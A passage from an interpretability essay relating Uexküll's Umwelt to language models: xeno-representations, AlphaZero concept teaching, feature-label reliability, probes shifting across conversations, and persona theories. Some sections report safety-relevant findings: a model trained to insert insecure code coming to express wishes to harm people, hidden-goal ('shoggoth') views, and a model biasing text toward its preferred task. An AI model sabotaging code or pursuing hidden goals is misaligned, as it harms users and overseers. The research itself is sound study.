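Bosch and colleagues could reply that AlphaZero and human players share a board, a set of rules and the aim of winning. That seems right, but their hypothesis allows constraints to overlap "on a deeper structural level", so anyone who finds an unexpected agreement can explain it by supposing a deeper overlap. The hypothesis makes a risky prediction only if researchers specify the overlap before they measure the alignment.

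They propose training networks under constraints much further from human ones, using neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, to find where alignment stops. For instance, researchers could train networks on photographs, echoes and chemical readings from the same places. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the networks' representations of those places will converge as the networks grow. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that they will agree only on what the data and tasks have in common, such as the position of obstacles. Researchers would need to calibrate the measure of alignment for network size and avoid flexible mappings with many fitted parameters, which Bosch and colleagues warn can hide real differences.

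### Distinctions outside human concepts

Even complete agreement between models would not guarantee that people could understand them, because two models might share a distinction that no human draws. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, address this possibility directly. They call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses *M*, and the part of it that people can adequately relate to human concepts *H*. What remains is

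*X* = *M* \ *H*,

and they call its members xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". They mention Nagel's bat as a parallel, but their claim concerns what a model represents and not what its experience is like.

One invented example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, to a late branch that changes the result of a computer program, and to a deceptive cadence, in which music seems about to close on one chord but moves to another. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers all four, but the feature might follow a more exact rule that excludes many wrong expectations and for which people have no concept.

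Pierucci and colleagues suggest that interpretability research almost always finds familiar concepts because its methods favour them. A probe needs labels, which people choose in advance. Even when an algorithm finds features without labels, researchers often judge the result by whether the features make sense to them. This fair criticism removes one reason for thinking that *X* is empty, but gives no reason to think it is large. Pierucci and colleagues expect a substantial overlap with human concepts, since language models learn mainly from human writing and human feedback.

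### What the cardinality argument proves

They also argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber descriptions. Let *Z* be the set of internal states that a network could have at some point in its computation. Any subset of *Z* counts as a property, for example the states in which a certain feature is strong. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One can number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the shortest.

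If *Z* is infinite, the properties cannot all appear on a numbered list, as Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows. Given any list of properties *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … and a sequence of different states *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, …, we can define a new property that includes each *z*ᵢ exactly when *P*ᵢ does not. The new property differs from *P*₁ on *z*₁, from *P*₂ on *z*₂, and so on, so it is not on the list. Since all finite descriptions fit on a numbered list and the properties do not, some properties have no finite description.

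Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes *Z* finite. With *N* states there are 2^*N* properties. One could in principle describe each property by listing its states, but the length of the descriptions then becomes a problem. A toy network with ten activations, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the network's properties can have a description that short.

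However, ten light switches have the same number of states and properties, and nobody would think they contain foreign concepts. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the system does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, but say that the argument concerns possible distinctions and that which ones a trained model uses is an empirical question.

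The argument seems even less relevant to *X* than this concession suggests. A trained network's weights and code form a finite string, so any distinction the network computes has a finite description, such as "the states in which feature 4,817 of this network exceeds 2". The distinctions real models draw are therefore all describable in Cantor's sense. The difficulty with a xeno-representation would be that people could write down its description without understanding what it picks out. Counting strings doesn't show how often that happens.

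### Locating a representation and saying what it means

The most useful part of *Xeno-Interpretability* is its distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can specify the coordinates or procedure that picks it out, and have interpreted it when they can say which distinction it encodes. They can know where a representation is, when it is active and what happens if they change it without being able to interpret it. In the study of line breaks, by contrast, the researchers could name the character count before they found the curve that represents it.

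Pierucci and colleagues give three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure reproducibly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of the structure, although the structure itself stays stable.

The first two criteria are sound requirements for any feature. To meet the second, researchers need the usual random controls and should also test the effect on data they did not use to find the candidate. The third, which has to establish that the representation is foreign to people, is much less reliable. A label may fail because the program that wrote it is poor, or because the supposed feature mixes two familiar properties.

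A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that failing to find a clean feature doesn't show that the model lacks the variable, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, data or number of features.

*Xeno-Interpretability* gives only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations, and some seem not to fit its own definition. For example, the "Echoid" makes distant tokens more likely to share a feature of their spelling, which is an odd regularity but one that people can describe completely.

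Humans can lack a distinction in several ways, and it would help to specify which. Their language may have no name for it, as English has no everyday single words for the two blues that Russian separates. They may be able to learn it only from examples, without being able to define it. Or they may be unable to learn it at all, and only then would part of a model's Umwelt be permanently inaccessible to them.

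### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An experiment with AlphaZero suggests that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from examples alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all been world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with one it rejected. If *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activation at step *t* of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ its activation at the same step of the rejected line, they looked for a vector *v* such that

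*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries as small as possible, which leaves most entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. No human label entered the procedure.

They then filtered the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether directions taken from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct *v* better than directions taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

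Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
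| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then brought it back to e3. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

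Other concepts were harder to learn. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept in which AlphaZero prioritizes space and active pieces over extra material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, because Black could reply by trying to keep its material advantage.

The improvement may not come entirely from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might look harder for surprising moves of every kind. Schut and colleagues think this matters less for world champions, who already look for such moves. They could check by training other grandmasters on equally surprising positions that illustrate different concepts. They made a similar comparison with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions than from positions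 illustrating the concept.

The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge humans can't learn, since the researchers deliberately kept concepts that were easy to teach. The novelty filter compares games, so it may let through an idea that strong players know but seldom use. The puzzle explanations use ordinary chess terms, such as weaknesses and sacrifices. The new element seems to be how AlphaZero combines these ideas and when it applies them.

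Still, Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. If the players did learn these concepts, they learned them before anyone could define them. The lack of a label would then be weak evidence that people can't learn a distinction, at least if they are experts in the subject.

### New words for model concepts

When a label is missing, researchers can also invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar words encourage researchers to assume that a model's concept matches their own. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI reported in 2017 whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has worked out.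 The young Uexküll had a similar motive for writing "photoreception" instead of "seeing".

They grant that a long enough description in existing words might replace a new word, but reply that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, though it does not show that models have concepts that existing language cannot express.

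In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested whether a model can learn and explain a new word. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only that token's vector. Each training prompt asked a question and requested the kind of answer the new word named. The example answers all shared a property, such as being flattering or being a single sentence long.

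The researchers then asked the model a set of questions about what the word meant, and a stronger model condensed its replies into a description. To check the description, they used it in place of the new word and measured whether the original model's answers changed in the same way. A score of 100% means that the answers moved all the way from the model's usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

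| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The row for "like" matters most for xeno-representations. The model used the new word almost perfectly, but the description drawn from its replies worked badly. Any English speaker can recognise frequent use of "like", so a model's failure to explain a distinction is weak evidence that the distinction is foreign to people.

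Some of the synonyms were strange. In an early trial, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned to associate with single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

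The transfer to a second model is striking, but people understand both the word and the behaviour, and only the connection between them is unfamiliar. Other odd synonyms may partly be remnants of the word whose vector was the starting point for training. Training for short answers started from the vector for "accurate", and the model's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training for flattery started from "single", and the synonyms included "unique" and "unmatched".

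The researchers also chose these properties themselves, so the experiment mostly shows that people can teach a model a word for a human concept. One other word comes closer to capturing a distinction that humans lack, because it stood for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model, a property people would have trouble spotting by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word and 28% when given examples in the prompt. A fuller test would start from an unexplained feature, train a word that activates it, and check whether people can learn to use the word correctly.

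### How reliable feature labels are

Most candidates for *X* would probably come from sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that produced the dictionary of features in the line-break study. Such a dictionary has too many features for people to examine, so a language model labels each one based on texts that activate it. Another model then uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

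In *C²R* (2026), a model wrote each label from 15 samples, and a judge, GPT-5-mini, tested it on 15 others. The judge matched human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This agreement supports using a model instead of people as the judge, but it doesn't show that the labels are right, since people and the judge may both accept a label that is too broad.

The choice of texts determines whether such a test exposes a broad label. If a feature responds only to contract law but is labelled "legal text", the label will still correctly predict that the feature is inactive on nearly all randomly chosen texts, because few of them are about law. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. In this example, those might be texts about criminal law, where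 the label would wrongly predict that the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a further check for "descriptive collision", in which the same label also fits unrelated features.

Autoencoders can also make a familiar concept look foreign. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with *s* might respond to "soap" and "stone" but not to "snake", because a separate snake feature activates instead. Testing one feature at a time does not reveal this. An observer who saw only the exceptions might think the model had a peculiar category, when the exceptions come from how the autoencoder divided the activations.

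A label can also predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, note that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on a model's output. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. They found that a feature can be interpretable and affect the output without providing a stable direction for steering the model.

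*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for descriptions written as sentences. It counts an explanation as faithful only if it correctly describes the role an internal state plays in producing the output. An intervention can test this directly, but rebuilding the activation from the sentence cannot, as the autoencoder that started from false summaries illustrates.

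These errors can mislead the search for xeno-representations, because a label that is too generous can hide an unfamiliar distinction under a familiar name, and a poor label can make an ordinary distinction seem foreign. Researchers could test a candidate better by borrowing from the chess study. They would choose a feature that recurs when they retrain the autoencoder and that has specific effects when they change it. They would then show people examples with feedback and ask them to sort new texts, including hard cases. If people succeeded, the distinction would only have lacked a name. Otherwise it would remain a candidate, though people with longer training or more relevant expertise might still succeed.

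## Why a model has no fixed set of senses and actions

Ticks of one species all have the same kinds of receptors and mouthparts, and their surroundings can't give them new ones. A language model's weights only partly determine what it can sense and do. A company can run the same weights with or without image input, connect them to a search engine or a robot arm, and open the conversation with instructions to act as a tutor or a fictional character. This is the biggest problem for the comparison with Uexküll's animals, because an Umwelt that changes whenever a developer changes the setup may not be worth describing.

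### What training, deployment and context settle

The table sorts the parts of a model's set-up by how hard they are to change.

| Level | What it settles | How someone changes it | Nearest thing in an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights and tokenizer | Trains the model further or builds a new one | Evolution and learning |
| Deployment | Input channels, tools and the harness's restrictions | Edits the software around the model | A hermit crab's borrowed shell |
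| Context | Task, role and conversation so far | Sends a message | Hunger |

Deployment can add only the senses and actions that training has prepared a model to use. A model that never learned to use visual tokens gains nothing from a camera, unless other software describes the pictures in words. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B-SFT, a model fine-tuned to write proofs in the formal language Lean. The model's accuracy at calling tools for weather, databases and file systems was near zero, so connecting such tools would have added almost nothing to its action space. Training on examples of tool use in Lean restored much of its general ability to call tools, even though those examples used a different format from the test. The retrained model still had trouble recognising when none of its tools applied, probably because every training example included a tool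 call.

The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis counts effectors, the means by which a system acts, among the constraints that shape the system's representations. But a developer can replace a model's effectors long after training has shaped its representations.

### One model in three set-ups

Suppose a company uses one set of weights, which accepts text and images, for a chatbot, a coding agent and the controller of a warehouse robot. The model receives the line "door 4: open" in all three.

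| | Chatbot | Coding agent | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the model | A user's messages | A request, files and the output of programs | Instructions, camera images and sensor readings written out as text |
| What it can do | Write a reply | Edit files and run programs | Drive, and move an arm |
| Source of the line | A user pastes it and asks what it means | A log from a faulty program | A sensor on the door |
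| Likely response | An explanation | A search for the code that wrote the line | Driving through the door |
| If the door then closes | It finds out only if the user mentions it | It finds out if it runs a program that reads the sensor | The next image or reading shows it |

The tokenizer produces the same tokens for the line each time. But in Uexküll's terms, the door has a passage tone only for the robot controller, while the coding agent uses the line mainly as a clue to a fault. The activations at the word "open" will also differ, if only because the earlier text differs. To test whether they also reflect the available actions, researchers could remove only the driving tool from the robot's schema and leave its text and images unchanged.

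### The same text under different questions

A model's context can change without new equipment. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Claude continued the text as if the sentence were an entry in the data of a programming notebook, rather than writing a poem.

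Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used the J-lens to test the effect of the task more precisely. Before showing Claude the same short passage, they asked it either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. The passage called for an adjective. When asked to predict the word, Claude answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the readout for the passage. When Claude was asked for the part of speech, words of that kind appeared at three positions. A passage about past events gave the same pattern with the word "past".

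Claude used the grammar of the passage under both questions, but the question affected whether the grammatical category entered the J-space. The question's wording may explain part of this difference. The same researchers found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it, and a question about parts of speech comes close to mentioning adjectives. Researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task by mentioning parts of speech while still asking for the next word.

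A second experiment used the character count that guides line breaks. When Claude only had to continue a wrapped passage, no numbers appeared in the readout. The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, and the line still broke in the same place. When they asked for the count, Claude answered 46, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, Claude answered F, and the swap changed this to S. Eleven passages gave similar results.

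The unchanged line break proves little by itself, since the J-space held hardly any numbers to swap. But Claude broke the line in roughly the right place without them, so the count must have affected the line break through other activations. Only the two questions made the count available for Claude to report or use in further reasoning.

### Statements that change sides in a conversation

A probe can also give opposite readings of the same statement at different points in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then put various conversations before the questions and measured

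margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)],

where *φ* is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all the questions. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores trade places, it subtracts 3.

A simple probe failed as soon as the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The researchers therefore trained the probe on such examples too, so that it could not rely on which answer the user wanted. The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. After a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, the margin became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed positive for basic science questions. A conversation about chakras had the same effect on questions about chakras. When two copies of a model argued over whether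 they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. If so, the direction may always have tracked what the current speaker would accept as true, rather than what is factual. The two usually coincide when the speaker is a helpful assistant. The direction's meaning would then have stayed the same throughout, and the researchers would have mislabeled it.

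These activations come from after the answer appeared in the text, so the probe results do not show that the direction influences the model's output. But in separate experiments, steering along a direction before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An intervention that works in a short test may therefore do the reverse in a long conversation.

### What post-training adds

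Post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change how a model responds to a text while still reading it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model, which had only learned to predict text. Both models read a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and was no longer in pain. One version of the message gave the dose as 1,000 mg, which is standard, and the other gave it as 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose.

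| Model | Readout for 1,000 mg | Readout for 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "pain", "now", "feels" | "pain", "now", "feels" |
| After post-training | "safely", "safe", "maximum" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |

These readouts come from the word "is" in the user's sentence, before the user has requested anything. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also ranked higher in the finished model than in the base model as each read the text. The researchers describe this as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's point of view.

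The base model also seems able to tell a safe dose from an overdose. In these comparisons, the two models went on to write similar replies, and the base model's J-space tended to show the relevant concepts once the reply had begun. The base model may also have represented the danger earlier in a form that the J-lens does not show. Post-training seems to have changed when a distinction becomes available in words, at least for the few kinds of message the researchers chose.

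It also seems to have added some monitoring of the Assistant's own behaviour. When Claude played one of 40 other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, which never happened in the base model. In another test, the researchers started Claude's answer with an option it had previously rejected. "BUT" was then very prominent in the readout, although Claude still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

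### The Assistant and whatever produces it

If a model can play many characters, an account of its Umwelt might describe only one of them. According to the Persona Selection Model, a language model first learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely this explains what AI assistants do.

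Part of their evidence is how training generalises. A model trained to slip security flaws into code may start to express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if training has shifted the model towards the sort of character who would sabotage code than if it has only taught a coding habit. The wider change does not occur when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, presumably because an obliging character would also comply. Further evidence is a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

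One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the underlying model is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part. Pierucci and colleagues point out that strange goals need not involve strange concepts, since people may be able to describe an aim they would never share. The opposite extreme is the "operating system" view, in which the model only runs a simulation and all the goals belong to the characters in it.

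One experiment shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user said they would toss a coin and ask Claude a question about dice if it landed heads, or ask it to plan how to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the finished model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

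The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the Assistant was not speaking. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can say that the underlying model shares those preferences. A defender of the operating system view can reply that training has let the Assistant's traits spread to other voices. The model might also have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. The coin toss is still evidence against the idea that a finished model merely predicts text as its base model did.

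An intermediate "router" view bears more directly on the Umwelt. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Bob when asked about those Olympics and as Alice otherwise. Neither character would be lying. But something in the model would have to distinguish questions about the 2024 Olympics from other questions, and a description of what Alice and Bob each know would leave that out.

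Researchers therefore need to vary the role as well as the input. A distinction that influences the output in every role belongs to the model more than to any one character. That alone would not reveal a hidden agent, since the model might well track line length for line breaks in every role. To show that there is an agent, researchers would need evidence that such distinctions serve a goal that none of the characters has.

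### The hermit crab's changing anemone

In *A Foray*, Uexküll describes a hermit crab that treated a sea anemone in different ways, depending on what had happened to the crab beforehand. According to Uexküll, the crab has a simple spatial schema in which any cylinder or cone of a certain size can become significant, and the anemone fits this schema.

| What had happened to the crab | What it did with the anemone | Tone |
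|---|---|---|
| Researchers had taken the anemones off its shell | Planted it on the shell, as a defence against squid | Protective |
| Researchers had taken the shell as well | Tried in vain to crawl inside | Dwelling |
| It still had its shell and an anemone but had gone hungry | Began to eat it | Feeding |

Uexküll explains this through the crab's "mood", which changes how the crab uses an object while its senses deliver the same image. A model treats "door 4: open" differently in different tasks, and it can report the character count in some tasks but not in others. Neither fact counts against the comparison, because Uexküll never supposed that an Umwelt pairs each object with a single response.

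*A Foray* also describes a counterpart to post-training. Trainers teach a blind person's guide dog to notice open windows and mailboxes that the dog could easily walk under, as well as kerbs that dogs usually ignore. These perception marks serve the blind person's interest, not the dog's. Claude's early warning about an overdose is similar because training has made the model respond to a danger that threatens only the user.

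These cases weaken the objection but don't remove it. The crab's moods arise from a few needs that recur throughout its life, and it has the same eyes and claws in every mood. A model's role can be almost anything someone can describe, and its developers can remove its image input or give it a new tool between one conversation and the next. The closest parallel in the experiment is the loss of the crab's shell, which changes its equipment more than its mood. But a crab without a shell still needs to protect its soft abdomen, while a model that loses a tool may have no lasting need of that kind.

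### Whether probes survive further training

Researchers usually train a probe in one configuration, so they need to know how far its results carry over to others. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", from safe ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model trained from the same base.

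The measure, AUC, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe request higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. Yet the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°.

A probe can still work despite this because it gives an activation *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are fixed after training. Changes to *x* at right angles to *w* don't affect the score. If the safe and unsafe requests formed two equal, round clouds, then after a rotation by an angle *θ* the probe would keep cos *θ* of the separation that the successor's own probe achieves. For the four reasoning models this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation therefore seems to lie in directions that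 the probe does not measure.

Changing the requests lowered the scores more than changing the weights did. On a second collection of prompts, the base models' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% in the second. The second collection may be harder, since a classifier that used only the text also did worse on it. Tsatsos also ran the chat models without their chat format, so the requests did not arrive as messages to the Assistant. The good transfer is therefore evidence about what happens when a model's weights change, but not when its role does.

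Feature dictionaries also usually carry over. In a 2024 test that Tsatsos cites, a dictionary from base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But a dictionary from a small Gemma model worked poorly on that model's chat version. Another study Tsatsos cites found that base-model features stay relevant after chat training but become active in different patterns, which it calls feature drift. An old label could therefore be wrong even where the old dictionary still reconstructs the activations well.

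Directions can even work in models from other companies, after some translation. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted linear maps between the residual streams of pairs of models, using unlabelled prompts. They used the maps to carry over a direction that makes a model refuse requests, and measured

*R* = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_own − *E*₀).

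*E*₀ is the unmodified target model's refusal rate on harmless requests, *E*_own is the rate when researchers add the target's own refusal direction, and *E*_carried is the rate when they add the imported direction. If these rates are 0%, 80% and 60%, *R* is 75%. Across 100 pairs of models, maps fitted to ordinary questions gave an average *R* of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the maps' data raised the average to 102%. Maps fitted only to school mathematics problems gave 2%.

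The prompts also have to match what the direction measures. The ordinary questions included 600 from a science test, but a direction for recognising correct answers on that test recovered only 16% of its effect. That direction measures a question together with a proposed answer, and the maps had been fitted to questions alone. When Armstrong and colleagues added proposed answers, the figure rose to 88%. Their results suggest that many transfers fail because researchers test a tool in a region of activations they never sampled.

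### New senses and new tools

The evidence is thinner for new input channels. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined three vision encoders with three language models. Steering worked about equally well for all three language models when the encoder was DINOv2, with scores for locating things in an image between 0.913 and 0.927. Another encoder, CLIP, had the lowest location scores with every language model. The choice of encoder mattered more than the language model, so it is risky to assume that a method developed on one image encoder will work on another.

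*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports preliminary signs that visual features persist through the early layers of the language model in LLaVA 1.5. If so, a dictionary trained only on text might miss them. Marks and colleagues suggest that training a model on inputs that people lack, such as genomic data or readings from industrial sensors, might make its persona less like a human character, since its training text contains few characters with such senses.

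Research on tools mostly concerns behaviour. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) divides the changes an agent may face into new kinds of request, new tools, new observations and new domains. An agent has to tell a cosmetic change, such as a new name for a tool, from a change in what the tool does. The same distinction would be useful for testing probes. A probe for whether a request is feasible should give the same reading after researchers rename a tool the request needs, and a different one after they remove it.

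Uexküll held that an animal can distinguish as many objects as it can perform actions, and that both numbers grow with experience. This suggests another test, because a developer can give a model a new action by describing a tool, without changing the weights. If the model then distinguishes two inputs that it previously treated alike, either the weights already supported the distinction or the tool's description supplied it. Comparing the activations with and without the description would help show which.

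### Assigning an Umwelt to a configuration

An Umwelt should belong to a particular configuration of a model rather than to its weights, because the weights alone do not determine what reaches the model or which of its outputs have effects. Asking what the weights can detect is a bit like asking what a nervous system can detect without saying which sense organs are connected to it.

The best transfer results concern changes to a model's weights, and some involve models from different companies. They suggest that many configurations share particular distinctions, but not that those configurations have the same inputs or actions. These results are therefore weak grounds for favouring the weights, even if successful transfer shows that a model's distinctions persist when its circumstances change.

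If the definition is too fine, every new token creates a new Umwelt and no two experiments can study the same one. It seems reasonable to count the weights, channels, tools and the developer's standing prompt as the configuration, and to treat the conversation as a state within it, as hunger is a state of the crab. This boundary is drawn partly for convenience. A long role-play can reverse a probe's reading without any change to the standing prompt, so researchers have to sample different states as well as different configurations.

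Under this approach, the Tylenol result would apply only to one post-trained Claude model playing the Assistant and reading a user's message. Researchers would need separate tests to learn whether the warning also appears when the model plays another character or reads the dose from a photograph of the packet.
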